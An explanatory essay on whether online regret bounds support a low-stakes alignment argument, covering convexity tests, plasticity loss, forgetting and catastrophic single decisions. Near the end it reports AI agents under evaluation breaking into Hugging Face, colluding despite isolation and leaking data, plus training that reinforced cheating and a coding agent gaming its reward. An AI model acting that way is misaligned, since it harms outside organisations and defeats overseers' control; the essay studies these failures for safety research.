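A useful definition has to fix the comparator independently of the deployed system. The comparator could be the model that the same training method would reach after many passes over all 10,000 reviews. Low regret would then mean that the assistant gains most of the benefit of that training while the reviews are still arriving. Developers can test this claim about how fast networks learn.

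Equal difficulty is also an assumption. Suppose one kind of reviewer approves every change that passes the automated tests, while another also looks for faults the tests miss and so loses 20 fewer units per review. SGD might find the first kind after 500 reviews and the second only after 50,000. The assistant would then spend almost the whole deployment as the first kind and lose about 200,000 more units than the second kind would have.

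Christiano answers that an alignment method has to rule out such cases anyway. But "not much harder to find" has to be read quite strictly here. If training needs n reviews to find M*, and each review before then loses up to 100 units, regret can reach 100n units. To guarantee the low-stakes goal of 10,000 units, training would have to find M* within about 100 reviews. If it took 500, regret could reach 50,000 units, or 5% of the total.

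A commenter on Christiano's post tentatively suggests that the comparator should be whatever the company would use instead of the AI system. If human engineers lose 10 units per review and the best learnable model loses 30, an assistant with no regret against that model still loses the company 200,000 more units over 10,000 reviews than its engineers would.

Christiano said in 2021 that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, and that he would change his mind if evidence showed that online bounds were a problem.

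### Measuring convexity along a training run

Because the regret proof needs the convexity inequality only between the training path and one comparator, developers can check it on a real training run. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, propose two measurements. The first is the convexity gap between the current parameters θₜ and a reference point u:

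gapₜ(u) = ℓₜ(θₜ) − ℓₜ(u) − ⟨gₜ, θₜ − u⟩.

If the loss is convex, the gap is never positive. Taking the previous step's parameters as u tests convexity on a very small scale.

The second measurement, the convexity ratio, covers the whole run:

K = Σₜ ⟨∇F(θₜ), θₜ − u⟩ / Σₜ ( F(θₜ) − F(u) ).

Here F is the average loss over the data, and u is the end point of a previous training run. The researchers estimate F from a large batch where necessary. If F is convex and u has the lower loss, K is at least 1.

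A smaller K can still be enough. For gradient descent, the sum in the numerator is at most DG√T on average, whatever the shape of the loss, because the proof uses convexity only after that point. If K is positive, dividing by it gives

Regret(u) ≤ DG√T / K.

The bound for the two review models was 10,000 units. It would rise to 20,000 if the ratio K were 0.5, to 100,000 if K were 0.1, and to the full 1,000,000 if K were 0.01, which is 1/√T. If K is negative, the sum in the numerator is negative too, and an upper limit on that sum gives no information about regret.

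The first version of the paper, from July 2024, covers two image-classification tasks and two language models. The researchers trained each with both AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, and SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients.

| Task | Gap between successive steps | Convexity ratio (K) | Effect on the convex bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | Negative, as if convex | Above 0.5 | At most doubles |
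| BERT (language model) | Changes sign often | Between 0.1 and 1 | Up to 10 times larger |
| GPT-2 (language model) | Negative, as if convex | Negative | No bound |
| ImageNet (larger image set) | Positive | Similar lack of convexity | No bound |

Both image tasks used the ResNet-18 architecture, so the degree of convexity depends on the data as well as the network. It also depends on the optimiser, as AdamW often took a more convex path than SGD with momentum. On CIFAR-10, the AdamW run looked fully convex relative to the reference point.

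The GPT-2 result shows that a loss can look convex locally without being convex over longer distances. The loss curved upward on average between neighbouring points on the path, but the inequality failed badly against a distant reference point. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar contrast. The loss always looked convex in its measurements between pairs of possible updates, but earlier work it cites found that the loss can rise sharply along the straight line from early parameters to final ones. A convex loss could not be higher anywhere on that line than at the higher of its two ends.

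Even a favourable ratio is known only after training, so a developer who wants a guarantee before deployment needs a reason to expect K to stay above some level on future data.

### What a negative ratio means

Regret can still be low when the convexity ratio is negative, but this proof cannot explain why, at least for the chosen reference point. The two-layer network from the earlier example, with output abx and loss (ab − 1)², illustrates this.

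Suppose training starts at a = b = 0.5. Gradient descent with small steps keeps a and b equal and moves them both towards 1, where the loss is zero. Measured against that end point, the convexity ratio is between 1.33 and 2. The network at a = b = −1 computes the same function and also has zero loss, but measured against that point the ratio is below −4. The regret is the same against either point because both have the same loss.

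Large networks have a great many such equivalent settings. Tran and colleagues measured each ratio against a single reference point, so GPT-2's ratio might have been positive against another network that behaves identically. For the alignment argument, any parameters that make the network behave like M* can serve as the comparator, so the bound requires a positive ratio against only one such setting. Nobody knows in advance which setting that would be, or whether one exists.

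Proofs about non-convex losses usually rely on smoothness, the assumption that the gradient changes slowly as the parameters move. Under the standard smoothness argument, the gradient after each step should on average point against the step just taken. Tran and colleagues found that it on average pointed along the step in almost every deep-learning run, although the loss still fell. They suggest that the parameters bounce between the walls of a narrow ravine. GPT-2 trained on the Pile dataset was the exception, but the pattern returned when they shuffled the data or switched datasets.

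They also tested a method that needs neither assumption. It multiplies each step by a random number drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For any differentiable loss, the expected change in loss then equals the expected inner product of the unscaled step and the gradient at the new point. In GPT-2 runs with this scaling, the running totals of the two quantities stayed close. An online learner can use this equality to choose good steps for a non-convex loss, but the method only guarantees that training reaches a region where the average gradient is small. Like local regret, this guarantee does not compare the system with an aligned model.

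### A convex bound that predicts loss curves

Convex theory has done much better at predicting how the loss responds to the step size. Developers of language models usually lower the step size on a schedule during training. The cosine schedule lowers it gradually along half a cosine wave. Another common schedule, warmup-stable-decay, keeps it constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a final "cooldown", during which the loss drops suddenly.

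*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares such loss curves with a convex bound on the expected loss of the last model. With D and G set to 1, the shape of the bound under both schedules closely matches the loss of a Llama-style language model with 210 million parameters, including the sudden drop. The theory also implies that the best step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and is about twice as large for the cosine schedule as for the other, as experiments had found.

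The bound suggests why a cooldown helps. With a constant step size, the last model's expected loss exceeds the comparator's by at most

(DG/√T) × √(1 + H),

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1). The second factor is about 3.3 after 10,000 steps and 3.9 after a million. With a cooldown that takes up a fixed share of the run, this factor stops growing with T.

Schaipp and colleagues then used the theory to choose step sizes. They extended the step-size schedules to continue training models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, and carried the best step size over from one schedule to another. Both changes noticeably improved the models, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between curves that the theory describes training.

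However, the match depends on using a bound for the last model. A standard bound on the best model so far, which normally also applies to the averaged parameters, did not resemble the real loss curves. A regret bound divided by T is closer to this standard bound, since it limits average loss. The experiments also used AdamW or Adam, while the theorem covers only SGD.

A cooldown is also awkward for a system that must keep learning. If the code-review assistant's step size falls to zero, it can no longer adapt. The company could keep training a main copy at a constant step size and regularly cool down a second copy for release, but the cooldown would add to the latency.

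### Fitting the bound to more models

Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, tested the same kind of bound on more models and optimisers. They replaced D, G and the lowest possible loss with three numbers fitted to each run. They fitted these numbers using half of the steps, then predicted the loss at the other half.

The predictions explained 93% to nearly 100% of the variation in test loss for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, depending on the schedule and optimiser, and 97% to 99% for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The researchers conclude that training becomes weakly convex after a short initial period. Earlier studies they cite found that the loss curves strongly downward in many directions at the start of training, and that most of these directions soon flatten out.

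Bu and colleagues also fitted a simpler formula to the final losses of language models, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input. They report that their scaling laws extrapolate to runs up to 80 times longer and models up to 70 times larger. In these laws, the gap between the final loss and its long-run limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the same rate as average regret in the convex theory.

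Other researchers' results agree less well with the convex prediction. Bu and colleagues assume the best step size is proportional to T^(−0.5). Among the earlier empirical laws they list, one has an exponent of −0.125, others range from −0.32 to −0.70, and some don't depend on T at all. For a run 80 times longer, an exponent of −0.5 makes the best step size about 9 times smaller, while −0.125 makes it only 1.7 times smaller.

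### How the same networks can look convex and non-convex

Both GPT-2 and ResNet-18 (trained on ImageNet) look non-convex in one set of experiments and follow a convex formula in the other. These results are compatible because the experiments test different things.

Convexity implies the bound, but a nonconvex loss can also follow it. Bu and colleagues use fitted values for D and G, which makes the test easier to pass, and they state that these values no longer represent a distance and a gradient length. The fit is therefore evidence about how the loss changes with time and step size, but it does not show that the bound would hold with the true D and G. A company would need the true values to calculate a limit on regret before deployment.

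The two tests also use different comparators. Tran and colleagues used the end point of a previous run. Bu and colleagues compare the loss with the level that the run itself approaches, and they cite earlier evidence that the convexity inequality holds between the points on SGD's path and the minimiser. A run can behave as if convex relative to its own end point but not relative to another equally good network, as in the two-layer example.

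This supports part of Christiano's argument. The loss that a training run approaches is close to what he means by the performance of the best learnable model, and networks seem to approach it at about the rate that convex theory predicts. But the experiments don't show whether that model is aligned. If training on the code reviews leads towards the reviewer that trusts the automated tests, a convex-looking loss curve shows only how fast training gets there. The fitted limit would be that reviewer's loss, even if a better reviewer exists elsewhere in the parameter space.

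All of these experiments also use a fixed dataset. Schaipp and colleagues define the loss as an average over one distribution, typically the training set, so training minimises the same function throughout. The results are evidence for something like a batch guarantee, not the online guarantee that Christiano's argument depends on, because a network that learns well from a fixed dataset may behave differently when the data keep changing.

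### Regret bounds for very wide networks

For very wide networks, theory gives a regret bound on any sequence of inputs. According to Bu and colleagues, several lines of research treat neural networks as convex in the limit of infinite width. One, neural tangent kernel theory, replaces the network with its linear approximation around the starting parameters. If the loss is convex in the network's output and the output is nearly linear in the parameters, the loss is nearly convex in the parameters.

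A network with one hidden layer shows how wide it has to be. Suppose it has m hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ tanh(⟨wⱼ, x⟩),

where each aⱼ is fixed at 1 or −1, the input x has length at most 1, and training adjusts only the weights wⱼ. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve whose first and second derivatives never exceed 1 in size. When the weights of unit j move by δⱼ, the output of that unit differs from its linear approximation by at most ‖δⱼ‖²/(2√m). Adding up the units, the whole network differs from its linear approximation by at most D²/(2√m), if all weights together move by at most D.

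Suppose the loss is convex in the output, with a slope of at most 100 units. The convexity line of the regret proof then becomes

ℓₜ(θₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ ⟨gₜ, θₜ − u⟩ + 100 × D²/(2√m).

The gradient is at most 100 units long, so the rest of the proof gives

Regret(u) ≤ 100D√T + 50D²T/√m.

The first term is the usual convex bound. The second comes from the network's curvature and grows in proportion to T, like the error from a biased objective. Developers can reduce it by making the network wider. For D = 1 and T = 10,000, the first term is 10,000 units.

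| Hidden units (m) | Curvature term | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 10,500 |

The network needs at least D²T/4 hidden units to keep the curvature term no larger than the first term. That is 2,500 units for 10,000 reviews and 250,000 for a million. The required width grows in proportion to the length of the deployment, so a network of fixed width eventually becomes too narrow to meet this condition.

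These widths look achievable, but they assume that a good model lies within a distance of 1 of the starting weights. In a network with 2,500 hidden units, the typical unit's weights can then move by only about 1/√2,500, or 0.02. Each unit computes almost the same function of the input as before training, and the network's output changes only because many small shifts add up. The comparator must also lie within this range. If recognising a subtle fault in code requires units that respond to new patterns, the best model in the range may be a poor reviewer, and low regret against it would be of little use.

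Extra width does not help if a good model requires every unit to change substantially. If each unit's weights move by 1, D equals √m and the curvature term becomes 50T√m, which grows with the width. With more than four hidden units, this term exceeds 100T, the total at stake for the code-review assistant. The bound therefore covers changing inputs, as Christiano's argument requires, but only for networks that can do the task without learning new features.

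## Neural networks retrained on changing data

Christiano wrote in 2021 that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with an online regret bound. Researchers have since found that networks trained for a long time by standard methods can gradually lose the ability to learn from new inputs.

### Loss of plasticity

Neural networks retrained on changing data can become worse at learning new tasks, a decline called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at what it learned earlier. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They gave networks a long series of small tasks based on ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 600 training images of each. After the network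 had gone through these images 250 times, they tested it on 200 others. They drew the pairs at random, so the tasks did not become harder over time.

The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

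A second experiment compared continued training directly with retraining from scratch. An 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old images as new ones arrived. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage. After 40 kinds of object it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The effect can be much worse in reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm also used to train language models on human feedback. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. The environment never changed, but the robot's changing behaviour kept altering the data it learned from.

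As the networks lost plasticity, their weights grew and many of their units died, meaning they stopped responding to any input. In one test on images of handwritten digits, up to 25% of units had died after 800 tasks. A dead unit has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent cannot revive it.

The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least-used units during training. Each new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not disturb what the network already computes. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates, and this eliminated the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 kinds of object. A penalty on large weights also worked well on ImageNet, where the network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. But several popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse.

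### What loss of plasticity does to regret

When the loss is convex, earlier training cannot damage a system's ability to learn. The bound for gradient descent with a fixed step size holds over any stretch of decisions, because the parameters at the start of the stretch are at most the diameter D from the comparator. For the two review models and a step size of 0.0001, regret over any 1,000 consecutive reviews is at most 5,500 units.

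Neural networks can violate both assumptions in this reasoning, bounded weights and a convex loss. Standard training does not project the weights back into a bounded set, so they can keep moving away from a good model. A penalty on large weights limits that distance, which may be part of why it helps. Dead units have no counterpart in the convex case, because when a convex loss has zero gradient with respect to some parameters, changing those parameters alone cannot reduce it. In a network, a large enough change could revive a dead unit and reduce the loss, but the gradient does not indicate this.

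Suppose the code-review assistant has lost plasticity and learns to give the right recommendation on 77% of each new kind of change, while a fresh network would reach 89%. If each wrong recommendation loses 100 units, the assistant loses 12 more units per review on average than the fresh network would. Over 10,000 reviews that is 120,000 units, compared with the 10,000 that the low-stakes goal allows when k = 1. Over 100,000 reviews it is 1,200,000. Regret against retraining from scratch therefore grows in proportion to T.

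Linear growth in regret against this comparator is consistent with the convex theory. If every task needs a different model, the comparator's path length grows with the number of tasks, so the convex bound on dynamic regret also grows in proportion to T. Against the best single network, the assistant's regret could be negative, since there may be no single network that handles all the tasks. However, the experiments contradict the expectation that a network will adapt to a late change as well as it adapted to the first. If it adapts less well to later changes, the loss it incurs while adapting may not stay small over a long deployment.

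The ImageNet test also measures accuracy after training on each task, whereas regret includes the mistakes made while learning. The handwritten-digit test is closer to an online learning problem. For each of 800 tasks, the researchers applied a new rearrangement of the pixels to all 60,000 images. The network received each image once and predicted its digit before training on it. The accuracy of these predictions rose during the first tasks and then fell steadily. Dohare and colleagues found the same decline when the arrangement changed only once every million images. Larger networks declined less, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some plasticity within 150 tasks.

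### Plasticity in language models

Language models are much larger than these networks, and size seems to delay the problem. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from each of eight languages in turn, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

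All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The largest model's score on the Vietnamese test improved by more than 1.5% before it started to get worse, and the researchers describe the loss of plasticity as relatively small.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the amount of training before plasticity begins to decline grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.83. A model ten times larger can therefore train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before the decline begins. By this formula, a model with 1 billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after 1.8 trillion tokens and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. They note that this is consistent with Springer and others' finding that 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune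 after more than 2 trillion tokens of training. However, 7 billion parameters is more than 20 times the size of the largest model Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested, and two of their eight models fit the formula poorly.

If the formula also applied to training on users' responses, which nobody has tested, a 7-billion-parameter model that trained on 5 billion tokens every five hours would reach the limit in about a year. It could reach the limit sooner if its initial training also counts. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on a fixed mixture of the eight languages, so abrupt changes in the data are not the only cause. All the models trained with a typical amount of weight decay, which also limits the size of the weights, but this was not enough to prevent the loss of plasticity.

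### Forgetting when old inputs return

Forgetting adds to regret only if old kinds of input come back. Under the low-stakes argument, later switches between programming languages should cause smaller losses if one model could handle them all. But if training on each language erases the others, the assistant has to relearn each language whenever users switch back to it, so total losses grow in proportion to the number of switches.

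How much a language model forgets depends on how it is trained. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning. They trained each of four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested it on the other skills, on mathematics and on two safety datasets. Supervised fine-tuning often lowered these other scores substantially, while reinforcement learning produced similar gains on the new task without noticeable losses elsewhere.

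Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the current model generates. Removing the penalty for departing from the original model had little effect in most cases. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused forgetting, but generating new answers before each pass through the data reduced it considerably.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and compared runs that did equally well on the new task. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. They also trained a small image-recognition network on labels constructed to allow perfect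 accuracy with the least movement. This supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the movement seems to matter more than the algorithm.

This is encouraging for systems that train on their own recent outputs, as Cursor's do. But both papers study one new task at a time, and a long deployment may require hundreds of changes in a row. Staying close to the original model can also slow learning, because on-policy training mainly strengthens answers that the model already gives fairly often. If the right recommendation starts with a probability of one in a million, as in the softmax example, a method that preserves old skills may take far too long to learn the new one.

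### A decade of monthly updates

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring regret. The researchers updated language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on text collected from the web between May 2013 and July 2024, using 114 monthly collections in order. They define regret as a model's average loss per token on held-out text minus that of a fixed reference model trained on all the months together. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter models, and negative numbers mean the updated model did better than the reference.

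| Method | Training tokens | Regret on the latest month | Regret on earlier months | Regret on later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates on new text only | 440 billion | −0.011 | 0.082 | 0.145 |
| Monthly updates, half on older text, with smaller steps over time | 440 billion | 0.016 | −0.002 | 0.154 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | 1.16 trillion | 0.037 | −0.003 | 0.163 |

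Updating on new text alone gave the best results on the latest month but caused the most forgetting. Mixing in older text almost eliminated the forgetting, and the updated models then did about as well as periodically retrained ones, or better, with 62% less computation. Unlike the 18-layer image network, the models did not fall behind retraining over the 113 updates that followed training on the first month.

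The best mixture of older and newer text depended on the subject. Li and colleagues tested the models on documentation for two programming libraries, NumPy, which dates from 1995, and PyTorch, released in 2016. When half of each update was older text, regret on the latest version fell from 0.070 to 0.038 for NumPy but rose from −0.002 to 0.032 for PyTorch. A code-review assistant that handles both old and new software would face the same trade-off.

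Measuring online regret would require scoring each model on the next month's text before training it on that text. The published averages instead cover either the month the model has just trained on or all later months, some more than ten years ahead. For models updated only on new text, the online figure probably lies between −0.011 and 0.145. An average over the whole period also can't show whether regret per month falls over time, as sublinear regret requires.

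### Systems that learn from their users

Some older commercial systems met the convexity condition. In 2013, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google described a system that predicted clicks on advertisements with logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Its usual loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is convex in the weights. The convex theory therefore applies to the model even when it learns from a continuous stream of clicks.

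The theory does not cover Cursor's models, which are neural networks. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The figures below come from the developers, and no outside group has checked them.

| Model | Time to release a version and collect data | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Tab, which suggests edits | 1.5 to 2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate |
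| Composer 1.5, a coding agent | About 5 hours for the whole cycle | 2.28% more edits kept in the code, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, 10.3% less delay |

Cursor reports that Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that the acceptance rate rose by 28%. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was that they saw fewer suggestions they did not want.

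Jackson and colleagues describe two practices that may reduce the problems seen in the experiments. The company trains Composer almost entirely on data from the current version, and it tests each new version for significant regressions before release. Users currently respond within about an hour of an edit, but the company expects longer waits as the agent takes on longer tasks.

The reported gains are improvements over earlier versions, but a system can improve with every version and still have high regret. Suppose the code-review assistant and a network retrained from scratch on the same data start with the same loss per review. The assistant's loss falls by 1 unit each month and the retrained network's falls by 2. After a year, the assistant's loss is 12 units lower than when it started but 12 units higher than the retrained network's.

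### How to measure regret in a deployment

None of these studies measures regret against a named comparator on the decisions a deployed system faced. The code-review company could measure it if it chose its comparators before deployment. One could be the original model, frozen, and another a model retrained from scratch after every 1,000 reviews. A third could be a model trained at the end on the whole sequence, to approximate the best model in hindsight. None of these models is known to be aligned, so the company could also have a panel of engineers review a sample of changes without time pressure.

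If the model trained at the end is a large network, it could memorise the results of all 10,000 reviews, including those due to chance. To prevent this, the company could divide the reviews into ten groups, train ten copies on nine groups each, and score each copy only on the group left out of its training.

During the deployment, the company would record every recommendation before the assistant trained on its result. Whenever the assistant and a comparator make the same recommendation, their losses are equal, so the engineers need to judge only the disagreements. If there are 1,000 disagreements and the engineers judge a random 400, the estimate of total regret has a standard error of at most about 3,900 units. The engineers should not know which system made which recommendation, and the standard they judge by should be independent of the training reward. Cursor's coding agent once learned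 to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. A score based on the same reward would not have revealed the problem.

For most disagreements, the engineers would have to estimate what would have happened under the other recommendation. The company could check these estimates by following the comparator in a small random share of cases. This works only for comparators that exist when the decisions are made, which excludes the model trained at the end.

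The company also needs to know how regret grows, so it could calculate the total after 2,500 reviews and again after 10,000. The second total should be about twice the first if regret grows with √T, and about four times the first if it grows in proportion to T. With a standard error of 3,900 units, it would be hard to tell these two growth rates apart when total regret is near 10,000, so the engineers would probably have to judge all 1,000 disagreements.

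Separate tests could identify the cause of any linear growth in regret. After every 1,000 reviews, the company could train copies of the deployed network and the original network on the same new reviews, scoring each copy's recommendation on a review before training it on that review. If the deployed network's copy improves more slowly from one test to the next, the network is probably losing plasticity. To detect forgetting, the company could compare the assistant's losses just after a programming language returns with its losses when that language was last in use.

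All of these comparisons use the changes that programmers submitted to the assistant, so if a lenient assistant encourages careless work, the comparators are judged on careless submissions too. The company could include this effect by randomly assigning half of its programming teams to the assistant and half to the frozen model for the whole period, then comparing total results. This would estimate policy regret against the frozen model, though imprecisely if there were only a few teams.

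## When one decision can do lasting harm

The low-stakes bound allows some bad decisions while the system learns. If one of them can destroy most of what is at stake, the bound O(ρk√T) exceeds the largest possible loss and guarantees nothing. A company also cannot measure regret over 10,000 reviews if something ends the deployment early.

### How the bound fails as the stakes rise

In the table, the total at stake in the code-review case stays at 1,000,000 units while ρ, the most that one review can lose, increases. The table uses T = 10,000, k = 1 and a constant factor of 1.

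| Largest loss from one review (ρ) | Bound (ρ√T) | Compared with the total at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100 times the total |

With 10,000 reviews, the regret bound equals the total value at stake if a single review can lose 1% of that total. A longer deployment does not help if an early mistake can put the company out of business, because that mistake also loses the value of every later review. With 100 units at stake per review, ρ, the most a single review can lose, is then 100T, and the bound is 100T√T. This is 100 times the total for 10,000 reviews and 1,000 times the total for a million.

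The table applies the largest possible loss to every review, even if only one is dangerous. The proof for gradient descent allows a finer calculation because it uses the sum of the squared gradient lengths. In the two-model example, if one review puts 1,000,000 units at risk and each of the others 100, the best step size gives a bound of about 1,000,050 units, which is still more than the dangerous review puts at risk. No algorithm could guarantee a small loss, because the earlier reviews may give no information about the dangerous one. In the worst case, any assistant would then have at least an even chance of being wrong on that review, for an expected loss of at least 500,000 units.

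Since ρ measures expected utility, a situation can be low-stakes even if catastrophe is possible, as long as each decision is very unlikely to cause it. A recommendation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying everything loses 100 units in expectation. If the assistant took this risk in all 10,000 reviews, the chance of catastrophe would be 63%. A regret of 10,000 units would limit the added chance to about 1%. But to train for this, the overseers would have to estimate the risk of each recommendation, because the observed results would look fine until the catastrophe happened.

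### Harm that needs a hundred preconditions

Some catastrophes require many steps that would each be harmless alone. Suppose an attacker can destroy the company's systems only if 100 conditions hold at once, and the assistant approves changes that create them one by one. As with the three changes that together exposed a customer database, the definition of Uₜ assigns the whole loss to the last step. The first 99 approvals therefore lose nothing and the hundredth loses 1,000,000 units, so the stakes bound ρ is 1,000,000.

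In this case, each of the first 99 approvals has zero loss, so online training does not discourage them. The first negative feedback arrives after the catastrophe.

The overseers could instead subtract 10,000 units from the training score for each condition the assistant creates. This would give the assistant a reason to stop earlier, but it would not lower ρ, which depends on real consequences. Even if each condition actually caused a loss of 10,000 units, the bound over 10,000 reviews would be 1,000,000 units, the whole total. The penalty could also discourage useful changes. If 60 conditions held at the end of the deployment and no attack was possible, the score would include 600,000 units of harm that never happened.

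Whether ρ is large depends on what an aligned successor can still do after the last step. If the attacker needs time to discover that all 100 conditions hold, an aligned reviewer who took over after the hundredth approval could end the danger by having any one of them removed. If the removal takes a day and the attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking in that time, the expected loss from the hundredth approval is only 100 units, plus any loss from the removal itself. If the attack begins as soon as the last condition holds, the successor arrives too late. It could have undone earlier steps by taking over sooner, but that does not reduce the loss from the hundredth.

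Random events can spread the loss over more decisions. If each condition the assistant refuses to create still has an independent 90% chance of arising, an approval that leaves 50 conditions missing loses about 500 units, one that leaves ten missing loses about 35,000, and the last approval loses 100,000. This gives the overseers a reason to penalise some of the earlier approvals, but with ρ at 100,000 the bound is still ten times the total at stake.

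### Failures that come together

Even when ρ is small, the failures that a regret bound permits may all occur together, as Wei Dai objected. If a system's regret so far is 1,000 units below the proven limit and each wrong answer adds one unit, the system could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the bound. Dai concluded that developers can't repeat a task a few times and assume that at least one answer is probably right.

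Christiano agreed that a system could fail 1,000 times in a row, but said he needs only a guarantee about average performance, which the bound provides for any sequence of questions. To be sure of one good result, developers would have to run the task 1,001 times, which he expects would still be a tiny fraction of total training.

This answer suits the task Christiano had in mind, which was to test whether another model is robust. If the testing system fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are wasted, but this does not mean that the model being tested fails on 10% of its inputs. One successful test among 1,001 can reveal a flaw, which the developers can correct before release. But when a system takes irreversible actions, one bad action among 1,001 may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

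Dai had also considered using up the regret during training. If the system had already made nearly all the mistakes the bound allows, it could make few after release, whatever inputs it received. Christiano called this extremely infeasible, because developers would have to know the exact bound and find every possible mistake in advance. The remaining mistakes could therefore occur after deployment, when Dai worried that human feedback might be far too slow for systems that think much faster than people.

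Christiano accepted that a change in the inputs might require more training data after deployment. He also said that developers generally cannot correct a catastrophic failure by adding data. But he was relatively optimistic that systems could learn enough from people to remain aligned on any inputs.

Copies of a model that share the same parameters are likely to fail together. If a company runs 100 copies of a code-review assistant in parallel, an unfamiliar kind of code change that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others too. No copy can benefit from another's mistake until the company retrains the model.

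### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials to the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. Some agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

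Retraining could not have limited the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 11 July. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators do not know. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

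The failures also occurred together. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack, some after recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Those 700 were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these experiments, so a low average failure rate would not have ruled out the attack.

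One OpenAI team had already noticed some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, and an outage on 4 July led the company to open a security investigation. The investigation's leaders did not realise how significant the communication was, and the evaluations resumed. Latency therefore depends on both how soon results arrive and how soon developers recognise a result as a failure.

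Faster training on the same rewards might not have helped either. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and that training then reinforced the cheating.

The incident does not test Christiano's bound, since the agents were running with reduced safeguards in an evaluation rather than learning online from a normal deployment. METR's independent investigation was also limited, because it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and lacked data on a small fraction of the relevant activity. Even so, the two accounts show that agents with network access can harm another organisation within days, before their developers correct them. The harm was far from a total loss, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

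### Why trial and error fails

A learner that discovers what is dangerous only by trying it may be unable to recover from a mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner with no other information cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

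Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error or that someone regularly resets it. Others use standard regret, which does not count the reward lost by entering Hell.

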